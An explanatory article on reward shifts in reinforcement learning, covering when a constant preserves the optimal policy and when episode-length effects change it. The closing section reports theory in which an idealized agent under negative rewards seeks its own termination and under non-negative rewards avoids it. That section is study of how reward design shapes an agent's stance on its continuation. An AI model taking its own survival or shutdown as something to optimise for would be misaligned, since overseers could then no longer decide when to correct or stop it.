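# Adding a Constant to Every Reward in Reinforcement Learning: When the Optimal Policy Survives and How Learning Changes

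## What does adding a constant to every reward mean?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it learns to make the sum of its rewards as large as possible. A reward shift adds the same constant c to every reward, so r becomes r + c. People mostly do this to get rid of negative rewards, and the usual choice is c = −(lowest possible reward). If the lowest possible reward is −5, then c = 5, and no shifted reward is below 0.

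Adding a constant c to every reward r leaves the optimal policy, meaning the best way of acting, unchanged in discounted tasks that never end and in episodes of fixed length. It can change the optimal policy when the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts, because those actions then also affect how many times the agent collects c.

Published statements often omit the condition. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) contains the lemma "The optimal policy is invariant to affine transformations in the reward function", which covers both multiplying rewards by a positive constant and adding a constant. The proof sketch starts from an equation in which every state has a successor, so it doesn't address tasks that end. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) likewise presents the optimal policy as unaffected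 by a constant shift. A blog post, *Optimal value function of shifted rewards*, derives the same result but then warns that tasks with an end need extra care.

### States, returns and Q-values

As an example, suppose an agent moves around a grid with four rows and four columns. It starts in the bottom-left corner, and the goal is the top-right corner. On each step, the agent moves one square up, down, left or right, but if it tries to move into the outer wall, it stays where it is. Every step brings a reward of −1, including the step that reaches the goal and ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

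The agent's state is its situation at a given moment, which in the grid is the square it occupies. Its actions are the four moves. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

The return is the sum of the agent's future rewards, each weighted by a power of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

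G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by 0.9, and the third by 0.81. The shortest routes across the grid take six steps, for a return of about −4.69. A ten-step detour gets about −6.51, and an agent that circles forever gets −10. The shortest routes therefore have the highest return, which is presumably the reason for choosing a reward of −1 per step.

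When moves or rewards involve chance, an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from every state. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, restate the standard result that in an endless discounted task with finitely many states and actions, at least one deterministic policy is best from all states at once. There may be several such policies, as in the grid, where twenty different six-step routes from corner to corner are equally good.

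The Q-value of an action in a state, under some policy, is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the agent is on the square just left of the goal and acts optimally after its next move. Moving right has a Q-value of −1. Moving up into the wall wastes a step and has a Q-value of −1.9. Moving left or down takes three steps in all and has a Q-value of −2.71. An agent that knows these Q-values takes the action with the largest one, so it would still move right if all four rose by the same amount. A reward shift is harmless as long as the same action keeps the largest Q-value in each state, which is guaranteed if all the Q-values within a state rise equally.

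### Q-learning, with a table and with a network

An agent does not start out knowing its Q-values. Q-learning is a method for estimating them from experience. In its simplest form it keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it landed in. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry in the table for the new state, which is the agent's current estimate of how well it can do from there. Multiplying this term by γ and adding r gives the target, a new estimate of the action's value. The error is the target minus the old entry Q(s, a). The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error each update corrects.

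Suppose every entry in the grid's table starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. After the first move, the bracket equals −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −1, so the entry for that move drops to −0.5. A move that reaches the goal ends the episode, so its target is just the reward, −1.

The target contains another estimate from the same table, which may itself be wrong. Updating an estimate towards such a target is called bootstrapping, and it spreads information about the goal backwards from the squares next to it to the starting corner.

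The Q-learning update rule adds, subtracts, multiplies by constants and takes a maximum. These operations work just as well on negative numbers, so there is no need to shift rewards to make them non-negative.

A table is hopeless when the state is a picture. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a neural network in its place, a function with many adjustable weights. The network took in the last four frames of an Atari game, reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, and put out one Q-value for each action. Their program stored its experience in a memory of the most recent million frames and drew random batches of 32 transitions from it. For each transition it computed a target y and adjusted the weights to shrink (y − Q(s, a))². The target had two cases:

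- y = r, if the episode terminated on that step;
- y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), otherwise.

This is deep Q-learning, which uses the same target as the tabular version. But updating the network's weights changes the estimates for many states at once, whereas a tabular update changes only one entry.

During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1 and left zeros unchanged, so that errors would have a similar scale in every game. This changed the rewards without adding a constant to them. Deep Q-learning has handled negative rewards since this first version, which beat all earlier learning approaches on six of the seven games they tried.

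### How a task ends

A continuing task never ends because it has no final state. For *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues built one in which a simulated ball pushes a cube to a target. Each time the cube arrives, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the target moves somewhere else.

In a task with fixed-length episodes, every episode lasts T steps, whatever the agent does. Pardo and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It cannot leave the second state, where every further step gives a reward of −1. The best policy is to wait for T − 1 steps and jump on the last. An agent that cannot tell how much time is left cannot learn this policy, so the remaining time has to be part of the state.

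The grid belongs to neither type, because the length of an episode depends on the policy. A good policy finishes in six steps, a poor one in sixty, and a policy that keeps bumping into a wall never finishes. In other tasks, better policies make episodes longer. For example, a simulated hopping robot whose episode ends when it falls has longer episodes the better it hops. Tasks like these, where the agent's choices affect the length, are the ones where reward shifts cause problems.

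A program can also stop an episode for reasons unrelated to the task. Someone training an agent on the grid might reset it after 100 steps so that a lost agent does not wander indefinitely. This reset is a truncation, a cut-off imposed from outside on a task that would otherwise have continued. Reaching the goal is a termination, an end that is part of the task and after which the agent can earn nothing more. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how a widely used software library for reinforcement learning environments separates the two, which its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, had not clearly done. The paper gives the example of a car race over a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent can cross the line in a way that would crash the car a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish is a truncation, the agent should drive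 as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

Towers and colleagues describe termination as depending on the state and truncation as depending on time. That is a good guide in practice, but reaching a time limit can count as either. When the fixed length is part of the task, as in the two-state puzzle, running out of time is a termination. It also depends on the state once the state includes the remaining time.

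In Q-learning, termination and truncation call for different targets. The future is worth exactly 0 after a termination, so the target is r, but it still has a value after a truncation, so the target keeps its second term, γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). Code that has only one signal for "the episode is over" tends to drop this term in both cases. *Handling Time Limits*, part of the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium documentation, marks that version as incorrect and gives a corrected line that drops the next state's value only on termination. The mistake can hurt learning. Pardo and colleagues trained the hopping robot in episodes of only 200 steps, using a different algorithm that also bootstraps. When the algorithm kept the value of the last state at each time limit, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours.

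One more convention lets a single formula for the return cover both tasks that end and tasks that do not. When a task ends, the agent enters an imaginary absorbing state, which it never leaves and where every reward is 0. A six-step walk across the grid then produces the rewards −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, …, and the infinite sum equals the sum over the six real steps.

The zero rewards in the absorbing state make the phrase "every reward" ambiguous. In the mathematics, adding c to every reward might include these zeros. In a program it normally does not, because the episode has ended and the code never produces them. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* warns about this difference.

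### Why people shift rewards

Some algorithms treat rewards as weights or take their logarithm, which fails for negative rewards, so people add a constant to make every reward positive. Some theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, and shifting and then rescaling the rewards brings a task into that range. When neither reason applies, people often add a constant out of habit.

Theorists usually rely on the invariance claim where it is true. Chen and colleagues, for example, normalise rewards to lie between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality" in endless discounted tasks, where the claim holds. Every policy's expected return then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Rewards can equally be assumed to be zero or below, as in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also makes its assumption without loss of generality. Gupta and Mahajan (2026), in *Operator-Theoretic Foundations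 and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs*, use non-negative costs, which are equivalent to non-positive rewards because a cost is a reward with its sign flipped.

Sometimes requiring non-negative rewards restricts the task. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses this requirement to show that a class of learning methods reaches the best achievable return when γ = 1. Adding a constant to meet the requirement is not harmless, because without discounting, a positive constant collected forever adds up to infinity.

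Recent applied work also does this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trains an agent to set a parameter of a genetic algorithm while the algorithm runs. The paper adds a constant b to the rewards and adapts the size of b to the problem.

In the grid, the lowest possible reward is −1, so the usual recipe gives c = 1. Every step, towards the goal or away from it, then brings a reward of 0.

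## When does the constant leave the best policy unchanged?

### Endless tasks with discounting

Take a task that never ends, with a discount factor γ below 1. If every reward rises by c, the return becomes

G′ = (r₁ + c) + γ(r₂ + c) + γ²(r₃ + c) + … = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + …)

The sum in the last bracket, S, equals 1 + γS, because everything after its first term is γ times the whole sum. Solving for S gives S = 1/(1 − γ), so every return rises by c/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does. The rise is 10c when γ = 0.9 and 100c when γ = 0.99.

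The expected return of every policy, from every state, rises by the same amount. If one policy was better than another by 3, it is still better by 3, so the shift preserves the whole ranking of policies. This is useful because learning agents rarely reach the optimal policy, and the shift doesn't change how two suboptimal policies compare.

A second proof uses the Bellman optimality equation for the optimal Q-values, Q*. In this equation, the value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

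Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E averages over the rewards and next states that can follow action a in state s. Let k = c/(1 − γ). *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* proves by substitution that Q* + k solves the same equation with shifted rewards. The right-hand side of the shifted equation simplifies as follows:

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| E[ r + c + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) + k) ] | Q* + k replaces Q*, and r + c replaces r |
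| = E[ r + c + γk + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ] | adding k to every entry raises the largest entry by k |
| = c + γk + E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ] | constants come out of the average |
| = c + γk + Q*(s, a) | the original Bellman equation |
| = k + Q*(s, a) | c + γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ) |

With γ below 1 and finitely many states and actions, the Bellman optimality equation has only one solution, so Q* + k are the new optimal Q-values. All the Q-values within a state rise by the same amount, so the same action still has the highest value. The proof requires the value of every next state to rise by k, which doesn't happen when an episode ends and the program sets the next state's value to 0.

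Suppose an agent can be in either of two rooms, one cold and one warm, and on each step it stays or walks to the other room. The task never ends, and γ = 0.9. The lowest reward is −2, so the usual choice is c = 2, which should raise every value by 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

| Room | Action | Reward before | Q* before | Reward after | Q* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | stay | −1 | 5.3 | 1 | 25.3 |
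| cold | walk | −2 | 7 | 0 | 27 |
| warm | stay | 1 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| warm | walk | 0 | 6.3 | 2 | 26.3 |

Staying in the warm room forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and walking there from the cold room is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. With the new rewards, these values become 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27, as predicted. Bad policies also stay in the same order. From the cold room, staying put forever is worth −10, and walking back and forth forever is worth about −10.53. After the shift, they are worth 10 and about 9.47.

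The constant has to go to every reward, because changing only the highest or only the lowest reward can change the optimal policy. Haeusler (2013) poses both cases to students in *RL theory II*, a university exercise sheet. The lowest reward in the two rooms is the −2 for walking to the warm room. If it drops to −20, the walk is worth −20 + 9 = −11, and the agent does better to stay in the cold for −10. Raising only the highest reward can also change the best policy if the action that earns it leads to a bad state.

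### The gain is c times the discounted episode length

The same bookkeeping works for tasks that end. Suppose the agent follows a policy from state s and the episode has N steps left to run, where N may depend on chance. The agent collects c on each of those steps, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. Write V(s) for the policy's expected return from s before the shift and V′(s) for its expected return afterwards. Then

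V′(s) = V(s) + c × L(s), where L(s) = E[1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹]

L(s) is the discounted episode length, and it depends on the policy. Without discounting, it is the expected number of steps left. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of answers to textbook exercises, derives the undiscounted version for a single episode, where the constant times the number of steps T is added to the return. The undiscounted formula requires the expected number of steps to be finite. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the usual condition for tasks with finitely many states, which is that every policy reaches the absorbing state with probability 1 from any starting state.

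With discounting, the constant can add different amounts to the returns of two policies even if their episodes have the same average number of steps. At γ = 0.9, an episode of exactly two steps has a discounted length of 1.9. An episode that is equally likely to last one step or three also averages two steps, but its expected discounted length is (1 + 2.71)/2 = 1.855.

If all policies have the same discounted episode length, the constant adds the same amount to each policy's return and their ranking doesn't change. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a more general result that includes the converse. Let F be any extra reward, constant or not. Adding F preserves the ranking under every possible reward function exactly when all policies earn the same expected return from F alone. The condition is necessary because all policies tie when every reward is 0, and adding F breaks that tie if some policy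 earns more from F than another. For a constant c, the return from F alone is c times the discounted episode length. So if policies differ in that length, adding c changes which policies are best for some reward functions, though not necessarily for the one in use.

Theorists use the undiscounted identity in stochastic shortest path problems, where the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. Some algorithms for these problems need every cost to be positive, so theorists add a small ρ to each one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Linear Mixture Stochastic Shortest Path* (2024) states that the optimal policy stays the same and that its cost rises from V* to V* + ρT*, where T* is its expected number of steps to the goal. The first claim is not true in general, because a route with fewer steps can become the one with the lowest total cost. The mistake seems harmless,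 because the proof appears to need only an upper bound of V* + ρT* on the new lowest cost, and the old optimal policy still achieves that cost. *Improved No-Regret Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path with Linear MDP* (2021) treats the altered problem as a different problem from the start and adds an error of ρT* per episode for solving it instead of the original.

### Tasks where every policy gains the same amount

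In a continuing task every policy has a discounted episode length of 1/(1 − γ), which is the result proved above.

In episodes of fixed length T, adding c to every reward raises every policy's return by c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or by cT without discounting. For 200 steps with γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the increase is about 86.6. Halfway through the episode, only 100 steps remain, and the value of the current state rises by about 63.4. The values of states at different times therefore shift by different amounts, but the agent only chooses between actions at the same time step, and the values of those actions shift equally. *Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, from the Technical University of Munich, includes an exercise to prove that adding a constant C to every reward in an episode of length τ adds a constant K to the value of every state. Strictly, K is constant across states but not across time steps t,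 since K = C(τ − t) without discounting.

Fixed episode lengths also help when the constant is unknown. Some systems learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of short recordings of an agent's behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) analyses a case where adding a constant to the learned function doesn't change how well it fits those choices, so the data don't determine the constant. If episodes vary in length, this arbitrary constant can determine whether ending an episode is desirable. The paper suggests that poor results in tasks with variable-length episodes may partly explain why researchers in this area often make every episode the same length.

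Random endings also leave the best policy unchanged, provided that no action can influence them. Suppose a game server has a 5% chance of shutting down after each step, whatever the player does. Every policy then has a discounted episode length of 1/(1 − 0.95γ), about 6.9 at γ = 0.9. According to *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the discount factor began as an imagined chance of termination in the agent's mind. On this reading, γ = 0.9 describes an undiscounted task with a 10% chance of stopping after each step. Its expected length is again 1/(1 − γ), or ten steps.

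Random episode lengths alone do not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, though. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot whose conversations vary in length, partly because of the user and partly because of the chatbot's own decisions. Adding a constant to the reward for each message could then favour some of those decisions over others.

The last safe case is a continuing task with no discounting, where the score is the average reward per step over an endless run. Over n steps the total rises by nc, so the average rises by c for every policy. In the two rooms, the average for staying warm rises from 1 to 3, and the average for staying cold rises from −1 to 1.

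### Why utility theory does not settle the matter

The belief that constants are harmless comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, in which a person who chooses consistently between gambles behaves as if maximising the expected value of some numerical utility. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding any constant leads to the same choices, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit put temperatures in the same order. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) mention this "positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory" before presenting their own result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the standard paper on changing rewards without changing the optimal policy.

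A single decision leads to one outcome, so each option gains the constant exactly once. A coin flip for 10 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, which is better than a certain 4. Adding 100 to every outcome raises these values to 105 and 104, so the coin flip is still the better choice.

In reinforcement learning, the outcome is a sequence of rewards, and its utility is the return. Under utility theory, adding a constant once per episode therefore leaves preferences unchanged, but a reward shift adds the constant at every step. Suppose that, without discounting, one route earns 5 in a single step and another earns a total of 4 over three steps. Adding 1 to each route's total keeps the first route ahead, 6 to 5, but adding 1 to each reward puts the second ahead, 7 to 6. The two operations are equivalent only when the constants add up to the same total for every policy.

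For sequential decisions, Ng and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the task, only two changes to the reward are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy: positive scaling and adding a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a function of the state. In a discounted task that never ends, a constant c has this form, because setting Φ to −c/(1 − γ) in every state makes the expression equal c. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that adding such a term lowers every policy's value from state s by Φ(s), so the constant raises each value by c/(1 − γ), in agreement with both proofs. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates the full list of changes that preserve the ranking of policies: the two above and one that moves reward between an action's possible next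 states without altering the action's expected reward.

### "Without loss of generality, rewards lie in [0, 1]"

Subtracting the lowest possible reward and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest brings rewards into the range from 0 to 1. In the two rooms, this means adding 2 and dividing by 3. Dividing every reward by the same positive number never changes the ranking of policies, so only the addition needs checking.

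In endless discounted tasks, shifting all rewards by a constant or scaling them by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. A problem set from Stanford's *CS234* (2022) starts with rewards between 0 and Rmax and multiplies each by (1 − γ)/Rmax, which puts every value between 0 and 1. In the shifted rooms example, this turns the best values of 27 and 30 into 0.9 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis that also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, states that shifting and scaling preserve optimal policies only if the environment is a probability measure, meaning that the probabilities of what comes next always add up to 1. Any missing probability would amount to a chance that the interaction stops.

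Assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 is harmless for guarantees about fixed-length episodes that depend only on differences between policies. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) bounds an agent's regret, the total amount by which its expected returns fall short of the best policy's over K episodes. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, its main bound grows like √(SAH³K), apart from logarithmic factors. Adding a constant c to every reward adds cH to every policy's return, so the regret doesn't change. If the original rewards run from −5 to 5, one can add 5 to each, divide by 10, and then multiply the resulting regret bound by 10 to return to the original scale.

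Requiring non-negative rewards excludes some endless tasks scored by undiscounted total reward. Suppose an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of −1, after which all rewards are 0. Waiting forever is best, with a total of 0, but any policy that leaves with some fixed probability on each step eventually leaves and gets −1, however small the probability. The algorithms in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* search only among policies that give every action some probability, so they could not approach the best total here. Non-negative rewards would rule out this gap between the best total and what such policies can reach, but adding a constant to make the rewards here non-negative would make some totals infinite.

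The usual way to keep the total reward at most 1 in an episode of H steps is to cap each reward at 1/H. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) makes the weaker assumption that no reward is negative and the total is at most 1, which also allows tasks with one large reward at the goal and nothing before it. Under the same assumption, *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) proves a bound on regret per episode whose main term depends on H only through logarithmic factors.

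Suppose an episode has 100 steps and every reward is 0 except the last, which is 1 for success and −1 for failure. Adding 1 to every reward makes the total 101 for success and 99 for failure. Dividing by 101 then satisfies the assumption but shrinks the gap between success and failure to about 0.02. Adding 1 to only the last reward and dividing by 2 would leave a gap of 1. Both methods preserve the ranking, but the uniform shift leaves the values about fifty times closer together. In the theory of Zhang and colleagues, the number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. At that rate, an error fifty times smaller would require about 2,500 times as many episodes.

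Some guarantees improve when the best policy's cost is close to zero, so they depend on where zero is set. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) begins with single decisions whose costs lie between 0 and 1. A learner uses n past cases to predict the cost of each action. If it trains with squared error, the bound on the gap between its policy's average cost and the best policy's shrinks like 1/√n. If it trains with binary cross-entropy, a loss usually used for predicting probabilities, the bound has the form √(V*·B/n) + B/n, where V* is the lowest achievable average cost and B depends on the number of actions and candidate predictors. When V* is 0, only B/n remains. With 10,000 cases, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001.

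Suppose no cost exceeds 0.5 and we add 0.5 to every cost. The costs still lie between 0 and 1 and the differences between actions don't change, but V* rises from 0 to 0.5 and the fast guarantee no longer applies.

Whether a task is stated in rewards or costs also matters. *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) points out that if rewards are never negative and the best achievable reward is 0, all policies are equally good and there is nothing to learn. But if the lowest achievable cost is 0, other policies may still have very high costs. Zhang and colleagues prove one regret bound that shrinks with the best policy's return and another that shrinks with its cost, and remark that neither implies the other. The leading term of the return-based bound grows with the square root of the best return. In a 100-step task with rewards of at most 0.5 and a best return of 1, adding 0.5 to every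 reward raises the best return to 51 and makes that term about seven times larger. Both papers also prove bounds based on variance. A constant doesn't change variance in fixed-length episodes, so these bounds don't weaken if the shifted values stay within the permitted range.

Multiplicative guarantees are especially sensitive to an added constant. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) studies algorithms that must find a policy worth at least (1 − ε) times the best value. It concentrates on non-negative rewards, because the requirement makes little sense otherwise. With a best value of −10 and ε = 0.1, a policy would have to be worth at least −9, which is impossible. A large enough positive constant lets even a poor policy meet the requirement. From the cold room, the best policy is worth 7 and staying there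 for ever is worth −10. Adding 100 to every reward raises these values to 1,007 and 990, so an agent that never leaves the cold room is within 2% of optimal. A guarantee of being within a fixed amount of the best value, such as 5, would still rule out that policy.

*Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adjusts the rewards so that a chosen baseline policy has value 0 in every state, which requires more than adding a single constant. The value of any other policy then equals its improvement over the baseline. The optimal policy stays the same, but a multiplicative guarantee now applies to the improvement still available over the baseline.

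## Why can the constant change the best policy when episodes can end early?

Adding a constant c to every reward changes a policy's value by c times its discounted episode length, so a positive c favours longer episodes and a negative c favours shorter ones. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) explains that subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it optimal to end the episode as fast as possible, while adding a large enough one makes it optimal to avoid ending it.

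The constant can change the best policy because it isn't added to the reward of 0 after termination. In Q-learning, the target for a move that ends the episode therefore rises only by c. The target for any other move rises by c plus γ times the rise in the next state's value, which includes all the constants the agent can still collect.

Discounting limits this effect but does not remove it. With γ = 0.9, the discounted length is 1 for a one-step episode, 4.69 for a six-step episode and 10 for an episode that never ends. With γ = 0.99, these values become 1, 5.85 and 100, so an agent that never finishes collects a hundred times as much of the constant as one that finishes after one step.

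Textbooks teach the contrast with a pair of exercises. The first covers continuing tasks, where only the differences between rewards matter. The second covers episodic tasks such as running a maze, where the signs of the rewards matter too, as the grid shows.

### Three small tasks

In the grid with γ = 0.9, three policies have these returns from the starting corner, before and after a shift:

| Policy | No shift | c = 1 | c = 2 |
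|---|---|---|---|
| shortest route, six steps | −4.69 | 0 | 4.69 |
| detour, ten steps | −6.51 | 0 | 6.51 |
| circling for ever | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The usual choice, c = 1, makes every reward 0, so reaching the goal is no better than wandering. A Q-table that starts at 0 stays at 0, because every target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.

With c = 2, the best policy avoids the goal. From the square next to the goal, stepping into it earns 1 and ends the episode, while bumping into the wall forever earns 10. A Q-learning agent that learns to bump into the wall is working correctly, because that is now the optimal policy. Any c below 1 leaves the best policy unchanged here, because each step's reward is still negative and the shortest route still has the highest return.

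If the step that reaches the goal brings 0 instead of −1, the limit on c becomes 1/γ, which is about 1.11 when γ = 0.9. A shift of 1 is then safe. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, so a six-step route is worth 0.59 and a ten-step route 0.39, and the shorter route is still better. Without discounting, every route that reaches the goal is worth exactly 1. In another textbook exercise, a robot in a maze gets these rewards without discounting and doesn't get any better at escaping, because a slow escape earns as much as a fast one.

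In the second task, the agent can finish for a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or wait for a reward of 0 and face the same choice again. Without a shift, finishing at once is best. If we add c to every reward and γ = 0.9, finishing at once is worth 1 + c and waiting forever is worth c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c. Waiting forever is better than finishing at once when 10c > 1 + c, or c > 1/9.

With γ = 0.99, waiting forever is worth 100c, and it becomes the best policy once c exceeds 1/99, or (1 − γ)/γ in general. People choose a higher discount factor to make agents more patient, but it also means that a smaller constant is enough to change the best policy.

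In this task, a time limit does not raise the largest c that leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the episode ends after 100 steps and the agent can see how much time is left. For any c above (1 − γ)/γ, the best policy is to wait and finish on the last permitted step. The agent then collects the constant 100 times and still gets the reward of 1, although discounting shrinks that reward.

In the third task, which has no discounting, a negative shift can make quitting the best policy. The agent can quit now for −1, or work for five steps with rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Working is better by 2. If we subtract d from every reward, quitting is worth −1 − d and working is worth 1 − 5d. The two are equal at d = 0.5, and quitting is better for any larger d. For example, subtracting the highest reward, 1, to make all rewards zero or below would make quitting worth −2 and working worth −4.

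### How small must the shift be?

All three limits come from the same calculation. Suppose the best policy's return exceeds another policy's by Δ, and the other policy's discounted episode length is greater by ℓ. Adding c to every reward changes the best policy's lead to Δ − cℓ. If ℓ is positive, the best policy stays ahead as long as c is below Δ/ℓ. If the other policy has shorter episodes, ℓ is negative, and c must stay above the negative value Δ/ℓ.

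| Task | Lead Δ | Extra length ℓ | Limit on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| grid, circling against the shortest route, γ = 0.9 | 5.31 | 5.31 | 1 |
| finish or wait, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 1/9 |
| finish or wait, γ = 0.99 | 1 | 99 | 1/99 |
| quit or work, no discounting | 2 | −4 | −0.5 |

Finding the limit does not require comparing every policy. In a discounted task with finitely many states and actions, a policy is optimal exactly when no change to a single action improves it. So it is enough to compute Δ/ℓ for each action in each state, assuming that the agent follows the old best policy afterwards. In the finish-or-wait task with γ = 0.9, waiting once and then finishing is worth 0.9, so the lead is 0.1. The extra length is 0.9, and the limit is again 1/9.

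A cruder rule works when the discounted lengths are unknown. They lie between 1 and 1/(1 − γ), so two of them can differ by at most γ/(1 − γ). If the best action in every state beats every worse action by at least g, any shift smaller in size than g(1 − γ)/γ leaves the best policy unchanged. In the finish-or-wait task, this rule only allows shifts smaller than 1/90, a tenth of the true limit.

If two optimal policies have different episode lengths, even a tiny shift breaks the tie between them. Choosing either one gives the same return under the original rewards, but a positive shift favors the one with longer episodes.

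The limit is hard to use in practice because it depends on the optimal Q-values, which the agent has not learned yet. But it does show why the usual recipe is unreliable. The recipe sets c from the lowest possible reward, which has nothing to do with Δ/ℓ. Suppose the agent in the finish-or-wait task can also bump into a wall, for a reward of −0.1. The recipe then gives c = 0.1, which is just under the limit with γ = 0.9 but about ten times over it with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 1.1 and waiting for ever is worth 10.

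Whether the best policy can change also depends on the sign of the constant. A positive constant cannot change the best policy if that policy already produces the longest possible episodes from every state, as with a hopping robot that never falls, and a negative constant cannot change it if it always ends the episode as soon as possible. A constant that is safe for the hopping robot may therefore change the best policy in the grid, and vice versa.

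### An ideal agent and certain death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove an extreme version of this result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study AIμ, an idealized agent that knows the exact probabilities of everything its environment can do and chooses the policy with the highest expected discounted reward.

The probabilities of what the agent observes next may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability that nothing comes next, an event they call death. They prove that, for every policy, death has the same value as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The proof splits the expected return into histories with and without death, and the steps after death add nothing to the sum. Death is therefore equivalent to the absorbing state described earlier, except that nobody chose its reward of 0.

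Two theorems follow. Both assume bounded rewards and at least one available action with a value other than 0.

- If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. Such an action is worth 0. Some other action has a value other than 0, and with these rewards that value must be positive.
- If every reward is negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Death is still worth 0, and every alternative is worth less.

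Subtracting 1 from every reward turns rewards between 0 and 1 into rewards between −1 and 0, which makes death the best possible outcome instead of the worst. (The second theorem needs the rewards to be strictly below 0.) This is the same effect as in the grid, though Martin and colleagues call it surprising because a constant has no such effect when the probabilities add up to 1.

The theorems cover only cases where death is certain. A follow-up paper, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), gives an example where death is a risk. On each step, the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has a 50% chance of ending the episode before the reward arrives. If rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky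 one is worth 2/3.

If we now subtract 1 from both rewards, the safe policy is worth 0 and the risky one 1/3, so the agent takes the risk even though no reward is negative. The risky policy becomes better once we subtract more than 0.5. Keeping rewards at 0 or above therefore doesn't make an agent cautious in general; it only rules out choosing certain death over a policy worth more than 0.

Martin and colleagues show that AIXI, a version of the same ideal agent that has to learn its environment, gradually becomes convinced that it will survive on the path it takes. It can never observe its own death, so all its evidence comes from steps it survived. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal, and a constant would still influence choices like that one. Martin and colleagues also tentatively suggest that negative rewards could act as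 a safety device, because a sufficiently capable agent would shut itself down, but they add that such an agent would pose risks of its own.

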